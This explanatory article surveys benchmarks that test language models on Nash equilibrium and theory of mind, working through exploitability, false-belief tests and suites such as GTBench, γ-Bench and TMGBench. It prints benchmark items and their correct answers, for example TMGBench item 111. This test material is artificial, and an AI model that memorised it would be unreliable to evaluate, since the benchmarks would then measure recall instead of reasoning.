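# Benchmarks that test large language models on Nash equilibrium and theory of mind in games

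## Equilibrium, belief attribution and what a game score is meant to show

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. Since about 2023, researchers have had them play games, from rock-paper-scissors to poker to party games in which some players lie. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some game benchmarks compare a model's play with a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution for a contest between self-interested players. Most of the others test for theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, aims and knowledge to others and using them to predict or respond to behaviour. People use the phrase "strategic reasoning" for both, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

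### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff matrix describes a game in which two players choose at the same moment. Each row is an option for one player, each column an option for the other, and each cell holds what the players earn when those two choices meet. In rock-paper-scissors, say that a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. This makes it a zero-sum game: one player's gain is always the other's loss, so one number per cell is enough. These are the row player's payoffs:

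| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to Rock is Paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by switching alone. No pair of single moves in rock-paper-scissors is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always have done better with a different move. The game has an equilibrium only if players can use mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both players use each move a third of the time, every move earns 0 on average against the other player, so neither can improve by switching.

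In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every move is a best response to an opponent who plays all three with equal probability, so a single Rock is no evidence for or against equilibrium play. To score a model, a tester needs many rounds or has to ask the model for its probabilities.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Few players hit the equilibrium exactly, so benchmarks need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is exploitability: how much best-responding opponents could gain against a strategy. Call the matrix above A, the row player's probabilities p and the column player's probabilities q. Then (Aq)ᵢ is what the row player earns on average by playing row i against q, and (pᵀA)ⱼ is what the row player earns on average when the column player answers p with column j. For the pair of strategies,

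exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

The max term is the most the row player could earn against q, and the min term is the least the column player could hold the row player to against p. The row player earns pᵀAq, which lies between the two, so the gap is the sum of the two players' regrets. A player's regret is the payoff lost by not playing the best available choice. The row player's regret is maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq and the column player's is pᵀAq − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ. Neither can be negative, so they add up to zero only when both players are best-responding, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

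With both players on the even mix, every entry of Aq and of pᵀA is 0, and so is the exploitability. Now let the row player choose Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, while the column player keeps to the even mix. The max term is still 0. For the min term, go through the column player's replies:

- Rock leaves the row player with ½(0) + ¼(+1) + ¼(−1) = 0.
- Scissors leaves the row player with ½(+1) + ¼(−1) + ¼(0) = +0.25.
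- Paper leaves the row player with ½(−1) + ¼(0) + ¼(+1) = −0.25.

The minimum is −0.25 and the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. An opponent who noticed the fondness for Rock could take a quarter of a point per round by always playing Paper. If both players lean towards Rock in this way, the figure is 0.5, since each could take 0.25 from the other. (Some papers halve the gap to get an average per player, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of papers that don't.)

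*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a study that trains models on randomly drawn matrices, gives a reason not to score a model's answer by comparing it with the equilibrium that a solver computes. If every payoff changes by at most some small amount, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies changes by at most twice that amount. But the same small change can make a standard solver return a very different equilibrium, so a model can score badly on the comparison because of a difference that has almost no effect in play.

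All of this depends on the game having two players and being zero-sum. In other games, equilibrium play loses much of its protective value. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

### When the equilibrium is the wrong answer

If the opponent plays Rock every round, an even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of 0 points. Always playing Paper earns 1 point a round. But the even mix gets the better score for closeness to equilibrium, because it has an exploitability of 0, the best possible. "Always Paper" has the worst exploitability the game allows, since an opponent who switched to Scissors would win every round.

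Both ways of playing make sense. The even mix guarantees an average of at least 0 against any opponent, without requiring any knowledge of who they are. Playing paper is a bet based on opponent modelling, which means forming and updating an estimate of how a particular opponent plays. The guarantee is useful against a strong, adaptable opponent, but the even mix gives up nearly all the possible winnings against a predictable one. Human opponents usually fall between the two, and economists describe their play with models such as quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes, and level-k reasoning, in which players reason about each other for only a limited number of steps.

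In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) tested open-source LLMs against an opponent that played Rock for 100 rounds. The models used the three moves about equally often, which would have earned them close to full marks on an equilibrium benchmark. Riemer and colleagues call this behaviour a "profound lack of theory of mind". The models could predict the opponent's next move when prompted to, so the paper separates literal theory of mind (predicting correctly what another player will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own play to it). It is also doubtful that the even spread had much to do with equilibrium, because a player who had no idea what to do and picked at random would leave the same record.

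### The false-belief test and its written versions

Psychologists had tested theory of mind in children for decades before anyone tested it in a language model. Their best-known method is the false-belief test. In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside their own knowledge of where the chocolate is and see that Maxi doesn't share it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

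A related test uses unexpected contents. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot look inside. What does she believe is in it? The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written stories of both kinds to a series of LLMs. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he reported that a model from January 2022 solved 70% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

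After critics pointed to weaknesses in the stories, Kosinski revised them. A respondent can pass a false-belief story by assuming that the person in it is always wrong, so he added three control stories to each task. In these, Sam's belief is true because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. He also ran each story with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), gave a model credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. The smaller and older models now solved none of the tasks, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski still thought the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

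Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed simple details in the original stories. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it contains chocolate. The probability was 98% when the story said that Sam cannot read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. The model was so sensitive to wording that a stray double space reversed one of the results, and Ullman had to correct an earlier draft. He argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average, since someone who answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table.

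That is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability, but it does not settle what was missing. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested the transparent-container story by adding one piece of information at a time. GPT-4 gave the right answer about 20% of the time, and stating that anyone can see inside made no difference. The score rose to about 90% when the story added that the character looks at the container "and recognizes what is inside", but was only 27% when she recognised what the *label* said. GPT-4 apparently had trouble inferring that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is, and a model could fail at that step while still reasoning well about beliefs.

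Two larger tests are *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) and *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *FANToM* consists of conversations in which characters leave the room and miss part of what the others say, with several types of question about who knows what. Humans answered every type correctly for 87.5% of the question sets. GPT-4's best result was 26.6%, although it did far better on some of the individual types. Kim and colleagues call this pattern "illusory" theory of mind. *ToMBench* has 2,860 questions covering eight tasks, all newly written to avoid stories that might have been in the models' training data. Humans averaged 85.4% and the best GPT-4 version 75.3%. GPT-4 beat the humans on the false-belief task, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the formulaic stories and the many similar examples available for training.

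Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's and gave them to GPT-5, Claude and two other models that work through a problem at length before answering. The models passed most of the stories but failed almost all of those with either of two alterations: transparent containers, and objects that lie *on* a container instead of in it. In one of these stories, a flower is in full view when its owner returns, but Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would go to the wrong place. There were only two stories per alteration, so these failures are only weak evidence of where the models still have trouble.

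### Why researchers turned to games

One problem with written tests is that they measure several skills at once. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM translate each story into a list of events, then used an ordinary program to track where everything was and who had seen or heard what. This raised GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 88.3% on a test about people moving around a household, where humans score 82.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly measure reading and bookkeeping. That may be slightly too strong, since recording what each character has seen is a fair part of working out what the character believes. Still, a low score on these tests is weak evidence that a model cannot reason about beliefs.

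The other problem is that answering questions about another agent is different from interacting with it. In the rock-paper-scissors result, models made predictions about their opponent but failed to act on them. A model can also act successfully despite failing the matching written questions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to plan actions that will leave another agent with a particular belief, without persuading it through conversation. GPT-5 completed around 80% of these tasks, more than the human participants did, and its failures on matching written questions did not predict its failures in the tasks.

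In a game, the model has to act and its payoff is its score, so nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. A researcher can also change the payoffs or the opponent and run the test again. Many games are too large to compute exploitability, so benchmarks often rank models by their results against each other. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength s, assumes that player i beats player j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ), and chooses the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Elo ratings put the same idea on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Both ratings describe a player only relative to the others in the pool, and neither can represent a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, "always Rock", "always Paper" and "always Scissors" would all get the same rating, which implies even chances in games whose winner is certain.

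### Four questions for every benchmark

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use the mirror test to illustrate how a test can lack it. An animal or child passes the mirror test by reaching for a red dot on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but this would not be evidence of self-recognition.

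Scores on a theory-of-mind test can rank language models in nearly the reverse order of their ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people, and LLaMA2 outscored the people at spotting faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 tended to attribute ignorance to the speaker whatever the story. GPT-4 did badly on the same test, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion that it could infer.

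Games are open to the same kinds of error, and four questions help to find them.

1. What is the target? It may be equilibrium play, winnings against a particular opponent, a correct prediction of the next move, or resemblance to human players. "Always Paper" is the best or the worst strategy in rock-paper-scissors depending on the choice.

2. Who is the opponent? A fixed routine rewards a model for spotting the pattern. An opponent near equilibrium offers no pattern worth spotting and punishes mistakes instead. Another LLM may share the model's own habits, in which case a good result might not carry over to anyone else.

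3. Could the model have memorised the answer? Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, is a serious worry with famous games. The one-third mix for rock-paper-scissors is in countless textbooks and web pages. Freshly drawn payoffs rule out recall of the particular answer, though a model may still know a general method, which is arguably what the tester hopes to find.

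4. Did the model really choose the recorded move? Between the model and the game sits a piece of software that describes the position, reads the reply and extracts a move from it. If the reply is illegal or unreadable, the software may ask again, declare the game lost or put in a move of its own. The details can decide the result. Software that replaces unreadable replies with a random legal move would give a model that never once answered properly a perfect equilibrium score at rock-paper-scissors.

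## Suites of well-known games: GTBench, γ-Bench and TMGBench

Early studies of language models in games mostly used one or two famous games, usually the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Three suites published in 2024 and 2025 cover many more games. GTBench scores models on beating an opponent, γ-Bench on playing close to a recommended choice, and TMGBench on naming the equilibrium of a payoff matrix.

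### Beating an opponent

*GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects ten games. Four involve no hidden information or luck: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim (players take matches from piles and try not to take the last one) and Breakthrough (a board game won by the first player to get a piece to the far row). The other six involve dice, hidden information or simultaneous choices: Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck), liar's dice, the dice game Pig, a blind auction, a negotiation over fruit and vegetables, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

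Each pair of players plays 50 matches and takes the first turn in half of them. The score is the normalised relative advantage (NRA):

NRA = (model's total − opponent's total) / (model's total + opponent's total)

A win adds 1 to a player's total and a draw adds 0.5, so 30 wins and 20 losses give a score of (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. A model that loses every match scores −1. In games that are not zero-sum, the totals are the players' earnings. The score counts only matches in which every move was legal, so it overstates the ability of a model that often makes illegal moves. When CodeLlama, a model trained for programming, reasoned step by step at Breakthrough, only 58% of its matches were valid.

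One of the fixed opponents was Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that simulates many continuations of a position before choosing a move. Every model, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, scored −1 against it in the four games without luck or hidden information. Duan and colleagues went through 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand. In 45% of the errors, GPT-4's plan was reasonable but its move didn't carry it out. In a third of the errors, it overlooked an immediate win or loss.

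Most of the other games ended about even, and GPT-4 beat tree search at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues read too much into these scores when they conclude that models are competitive in games involving chance. Luck moves any score towards zero, and tree search is a weaker opponent when it can't see the other player's card. In liar's dice, where chance matters little because there are only two dice, the models again scored close to −1.

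When the models played GPT-3.5 instead, GPT-4 averaged 0.13 over the ten games, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.04 and Llama 2 70B averaged −0.20. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play.

### Playing close to a recommended choice

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, introduced γ-Bench to test models in larger groups. Ten copies of one model play eight games, which fall into three categories:

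- In the "cooperative" games, the equilibrium is also good for the group. Players guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, decide whether to visit a bar that is only fun if at most 60% of them go, or claim shares of a pot that pays nothing if the claims exceed it.
- In the "betraying" games, a player gains at the others' expense. These are a public goods game, a restaurant meal with a shared bill (the Diner's Dilemma) and a sealed-bid auction.
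- In the "sequential" games, players take turns. They shoot at each other with different hit rates, or they are pirates who vote on how to divide some gold and throw the proposer overboard if the vote fails.

Each game has its own formula, which turns the choices into a score from 0 to 100. In the public goods game, each player has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and the ten players split it equally. If the average contribution is c, then

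score = 100 × (20 − c) / 20

A player who puts in one token gets back 2/10 of a token, so a player always ends up with more by keeping everything, which earns the full score of 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 by never contributing. GPT-3.5 scored 38.9, which corresponds to contributing about 12 tokens per player. If all ten players had contributed everything, each would have finished the round with 40 tokens instead of the 20 that Gemini's copies kept.

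Gemini 1.5 Pro came first of 13 models with an overall score of 69.8, ahead of GPT-4o at 66.7 and Llama 3.1 70B at 65.9. The three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 42.7 and 45.1. This table, too, covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

It is unclear what the overall score measures. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 in the public goods game but 0.9 in the Diner's Dilemma, although both games have the same kind of incentive. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish costs 10 more than the cheap one and is worth only 5 more to the eater. But when ten people share the bill, ordering it adds only 1 to the eater's own share, so everyone has a reason to order it. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to caution, because GPT-4 avoided investing tokens in one game and spending money on food in the other. If they are right, its high score in the public goods game is not evidence that it understood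 the incentive.

A more serious problem is that the auction formula gives its highest score to a bid that would almost never win. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, but the score is the average percentage by which players bid below what the item is worth to them, so a bid of zero would earn 100. If the ten bidders' values are spread evenly over a known range and the other nine each bid 90% of their value, a player with value v who bids b has an expected profit proportional to (v − b)b⁹, which is highest at b = 0.9v. Everyone bidding 90% is therefore an equilibrium, and it would score only 10 out of 100. The oldest GPT-3.5 version scored 10.3, almost exactly the equilibrium score, and ranked well below Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 37.1.

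### Naming the equilibrium

Two-by-two games, with two players and two options each, are simple enough to list completely. If each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties, there are 4! = 24 possible rankings per player and 24 × 24 = 576 matrices. Swapping the rows or the columns only relabels the options, so every game appears four times, which leaves 144 types. David Robinson and David Goforth arranged them in a 12-by-12 grid in 2005. Games that look the same to both players, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, lie on one diagonal, and every other game has a mirror image with the roles reversed.

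*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has a test item for each type. GPT-4o turned each matrix into five short stories, and human reviewers sent faulty drafts back for correction. This gave 720 stories on subjects such as business, law and transport.

Of the 144 types, 108 have one equilibrium without randomising, 18 have two and 18 have none. Like rock-paper-scissors, the last 18 have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but its probabilities depend on how much a player prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking doesn't show. The correct answer for these games in TMGBench is an empty list.

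The table gives the percentage of bare matrices for which each model's answer was exactly right, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| o3-mini | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 54.3 |

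The top three models are from 2025, and the other four are from 2024. The top three reason at length before they answer, even without being instructed to, and their scores on this part of the test are close to the maximum. GPT-4o's 80.4% combines scores of 92% on games with one equilibrium, 54% on games with two and 35% on games with none.

Wang and colleagues also combine stories into harder tasks. In the sequential form, a model solves three, five or ten games one after another. In the parallel form, it gets them all at once. An attempt at either form counts as correct only if every answer is right. GPT-4o did very badly at this, and even o3-mini, the best of the four models tested, sometimes failed. Some decline would be expected even if the sequence added no difficulty, because a model that solves 93% of single games would get ten in a row right only about half the time.

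The nested form is more interesting because it tests planning. It links a preliminary game to a core game. For example, one outcome in the preliminary game might bar player A from an option in the core game. Players put the core game first, so they can benefit from accepting a worse result in the preliminary one. The model has to predict how the preliminary game will end, and the designers keep only pairs in which the link changes the answer. The models did reasonably well with two linked games, at 20 attempts per configuration.

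### One item from start to finish

The item numbered 111 has this matrix, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

In one of its stories, A is Sarah, who owns a small coffee shop, and B is Mark, who owns a large chain. Sarah can keep her prices steady (A1) or lower them (A2). Mark can keep his current operations (B1) or expand into her area (B2).

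Sarah should lower her prices whatever Mark does, because she gets 2 instead of 1 if he stays put and 4 instead of 3 if he expands. Mark should stay put whatever Sarah does, because he gets 4 instead of 3 if she keeps prices steady and 2 instead of 1 if she lowers them. In the only equilibrium, (A2, B1), Sarah lowers her prices, Mark stays put, and each gets 2. Each would get 3 at (A1, B2), where Sarah keeps prices steady and Mark expands, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

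The model plays a spectator who reads the scenario and lists the likely combinations of choices. In one version of the prompt, the model first takes A's perspective, tries to work out what B will do and makes a choice, then does the same from B's perspective. A harder version adds that the other player may also be reasoning about the player whose perspective the model has taken. The correct list contains only the pair (A2, B1), so an answer that adds a second pair is wrong.

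A second measure, inconsistency, gives partial credit. For each of the four cells, it takes the difference between how often the model named the cell and how often it should have, then squares the differences and averages them. If the correct answer is (A2, B1) and a model gives it in three of four attempts and (A1, B2) in the other, the model is exactly right 75% of the time and its inconsistency is (0.25² + 0.25²)/4, or about 3%.

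Wang and colleagues see the perspective-taking prompts as a test of theory of mind. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 72% to nearly 100% on games with one equilibrium but fell from 71% to 47% on games with two. The coffee-shop item needs no theory of mind, because each owner has a best choice that doesn't depend on what the other does. In all 108 games with one equilibrium, at least one player has such a choice. The prompt may have helped just by reminding the model to check each player's options in turn.

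GPT-4o mini's mistakes on the games without an equilibrium support this reading. In one answer, the model worked out every best response correctly but then listed two cells as equilibria, although in both of them one player would have done better by switching. The model made its error when combining the best responses, a step that has little to do with reasoning about other minds.

The coffee-shop story also contains a mistake that the reviewers missed. The scenario matches the matrix, but the file includes a list of Sarah's preferences that swaps two outcomes. On this list, steady prices are worth 3 to her if Mark stays put and 1 if he expands. With these values, she should keep her prices steady when Mark stays put, which moves the equilibrium to (A1, B1). The swapped version is arguably the more natural story, since a small shop is unlikely to welcome a chain's expansion.

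### Familiar games and unfamiliar stories

The most obvious objection to all three suites is that models have seen these games in training. Huang and colleagues respond by changing the numbers, which is a good check only if the right answer changes too. They ran the public goods game with the pot multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, but with ten players, a player always earns the most by contributing nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 on all five versions, as would any model that had memorised "don't contribute". GPT-3.5 did fail the check, contributing more than half its tokens even when the pot was multiplied by zero.

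The guessing game gives better evidence of whether models are recalling answers. When the target is two-thirds of the average guess, reasoning pushes guesses down towards 0, and when it is four-thirds, reasoning pushes them up towards 100. GPT-4o scored 94.9 on the familiar two-thirds version but 46.2 on the four-thirds version, which strongly suggests that it was partly recalling the familiar answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 95 on both.

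Wang and colleagues rely on their newly written stories to avoid testing memorised text. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict, and found no sign that three open models had seen the items before. This suggests that the models had not memorised the wording, but a model could still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma in a new story. Wang and colleagues accept that this may make famous games easier, and they regard such recognition as legitimate prior knowledge, like a card player's experience. Their defence is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can solve such games, but weaker if the aim is to show that it reasons from the payoffs. Scores do drop on matrices without a familiar name. Other researchers have gone further by generating new games for each test.

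New stories can also cause a problem, because the story itself can change a model's choice. Lorè and Heydari (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games in different settings. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which a joint project gives the highest payoff, but only if both players join. The models' choices depended on the setting as well as on the payoffs.

In TMGBench, several models did worse on the stories than on the bare matrices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on games with no equilibrium was less than a quarter as high on the stories. Wang and colleagues treat a matrix and its stories as the same problem, so they count the drop as a failure of reasoning. That seems right for their items, since the coffee-shop scenario states the payoffs as numbers. This interpretation would be less convincing for stories that leave the payoffs implicit, where a sensible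 answer might take into account the law, reputation or a friendship.

Even the wording of the rules can change a model's score. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their instructions four times, and GPT-3.5's score in the Diner's Dilemma ranged from 0 to 57 across the five versions. One rewrite of the guessing game changed the rules themselves by replacing the average with the median, so not all of the variation between versions is due to the tested model's sensitivity to wording.

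### Opponents and rival equilibria

A model's win rate depends on its opponents. GTBench's Elo ratings compare six models over five games. GPT-4 came first with 1592 and Llama 3 70B second with 1577, a lead that corresponds to winning about 52% of the time. The order also changed from game to game. CodeLlama had the highest rating at tic-tac-toe and GPT-4 was below Llama 2 70B at Kuhn poker, so a different mix of games could easily have produced another winner.

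Duan and colleagues partly answer this objection by including tree search as an opponent, which stays the same whichever models are in the pool. But when every model scores −1 against an opponent, those scores can't be used to rank them. Random play, their other fixed opponent, has the opposite problem, because most models beat it comfortably.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that γ-Bench, which uses ten copies of one model, doesn't test mixed groups, and they leave these to later work. They did run a small experiment with GPT-4o, which had scored 94.3 for closeness to equilibrium among its copies. In the guessing game, they told it how the other players would choose. GPT-4o chose 0 when told that the others were smart and would always choose 0. When told that the others were stupid and would choose at random, it also guessed at random, though it should have guessed about 33, which is two-thirds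 of the expected average of 50.

A game can also have several equilibria, all equally correct. γ-Bench handles this well in a game where ten players claim shares of a pot of 100. Any set of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, including one claim of 91 and nine of 1. The score depends only on how far the total is from 100, so all of these sets get a perfect score.

The formula for the guessing game works less well. If the target is the average itself, the players all win whenever they choose the same number, so every number from 0 to 100 is an equilibrium. But the formula gives full marks only for an average of 50. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 5.3 on this version, which means that its copies came close to an equilibrium, with almost all their guesses near one end of the range.

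TMGBench avoids the problem by requiring the model to list every equilibrium, but a player has to choose one. Two drivers may know that they can both keep left or both keep right, and still not know which side to take. A model could score 100% on TMGBench without being able to make that choice.

### Whether equilibrium is the right target

The correct answer to the coffee-shop item describes two people who each get 2 when they could have had 3. Because the question is about equilibrium, a model that gives this answer isn't endorsing the outcome. The difficulty arises when a benchmark scores a model's own choices by the same standard, as γ-Bench does in the public goods game.

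GTBench has a similar difficulty in its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that player goes free and the other serves three years. The regret score is 0 for testifying, 1 for staying silent when the other testifies, and 2 when both stay silent, so the best joint outcome produces the most regret. By the prison terms, the score for mutual silence should be 1, since a player who switched would save one year. CodeLlama did better than GPT-4 because GPT-4 stayed silent more often. Duan and colleagues suspect this tendency results from GPT-4's training on human preferences.

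Staying silent may also have been the better strategy because the game is repeated. GTBench's fixed opponent for this game is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. A player serves the least time against tit-for-tat by staying silent in every round except the last, but the regret formula would penalise almost all of those moves.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores whether the two players reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Its 1,535 scenarios come from a catalogue of AI risks and take the form of six symmetric games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst result is that neither does. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose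 to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. If the coffee shop example were scored by total payoff, the right result would be (A1, B2), with a total of 6, and the answer that TMGBench marks as correct would be a failure.

Across 15 models, pairs of copies reached the best total payoff in 61% of scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did so in 47% on average, but individual models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 8% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models made the equilibrium choice about 91% of the time on average. Most of them can evidently find the equilibrium, so their choices in the stories depend largely on how they interpret the task. Total payoff therefore reflects a model's priorities more than its skill.

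The rate of best outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average when different models played each other than when copies of the same model did, and the loss fell mainly on the most cooperative models. Predicting the other side correctly doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In some of the Chicken scenarios, Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts that led each model to expect the other to give way. Many models then kept going, which is the best response to that expectation. Cases in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

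## Unnamed payoff matrices: computing an equilibrium or recalling it

The matrices in TMGBench are unnamed, but they cover only 144 types of game, some of them famous. A model could get the famous ones right by recognising the game and recalling its solution. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models handle textbook games this way, and predicts that they will have limited success on games whose solutions they have never seen. Researchers have tested the idea by changing a famous game's payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, and by generating entire matrices at random.

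### Changing the payoffs of a famous game

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ, so in equilibrium both show heads half the time. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested an open model, Mistral v0.3, on this game. The model stated the equilibrium correctly when asked, but it played heads in 78% of 1,000 runs. When explicitly told to play the equilibrium, it played heads 82% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, it never played paper without that instruction.

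The model did better when Silva asked it to make its choice in Python code, because it wrote a program that chose heads or tails with equal probability. Silva then raised the first player's prize for matching on heads from 1 to 7 and gave the model the second player's role. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player earns on average 7q − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal when q = 1/5, so the model should have shown heads a fifth of the time, but its code still chose heads half the time.

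This looks like recall of the textbook answer, but Silva shows only one reply for each modified game. The result also depends on which role the model was given. The first player still plays heads half the time in equilibrium after the change, so the same code would have been correct in that role.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, made a similar change to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, and so should turn down any offer below 40. Only one of twelve open models set its cut-off at 40, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Two moved their cut-offs in the wrong direction. Three had no cut-off in either version,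 which looks more like a failure to take the offers into account than like recall.

### A random matrix from prompt to score

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues used randomly generated games instead of a famous one. Their program fills a zero-sum matrix with random whole numbers between −9 and 9, then rescales them. The model sees only the grid of numbers. It must reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with two lists of probabilities that give a mixed strategy for each player. The score is the exploitability of this pair divided by twice the payoff range (the largest payoff minus the smallest). An answer succeeds if its score is below 0.10.

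Suppose that the program draws this matrix (rescaling doesn't affect the score, so the original numbers will do):

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 6 | −3 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses R1 10% of the time and the column player chooses C1 40% of the time. Both rows then earn 0.6 on average, and so do both columns, so neither player can gain by switching. The payoff range is 6 − (−3) = 9, so the exploitability is divided by 18. Here is how three possible answers would score:

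- The equilibrium itself has an exploitability of 0 and a score of 0.
- If both players mix evenly, the row player could earn 1.5 by always choosing R1, and the column player could hold the row player to −1 by always choosing C2. The exploitability is 2.5 and the score is 2.5/18, or about 0.14, which is a failure.
- If the answer is "always R2" and "always C2", the row player earns 1 and can't do better. The column player could reduce this to 0 by switching to C1. The exploitability is 1 and the score is 1/18, or about 0.06, which is a success.

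The last answer passes even though the column player never uses an option played 40% of the time in equilibrium, because the threshold is more lenient than it looks. Exploitability can't exceed the payoff range, so the worst possible score is 0.5, and an answer can pass with almost a fifth of that error.

### Why not compare the answer with a solver's

The alternative measure is the distance between the model's probabilities and the equilibrium that a solver computes, but a small change in the payoffs can change that equilibrium abruptly. Nie and colleagues prove that exploitability changes by at most twice as much as the payoffs. This is because a row's average payoff against a fixed opponent, being a weighted average of the numbers in that row, can't change by more than the payoffs do. The same is true of the highest row average and the lowest column average, and exploitability is the difference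 between these two.

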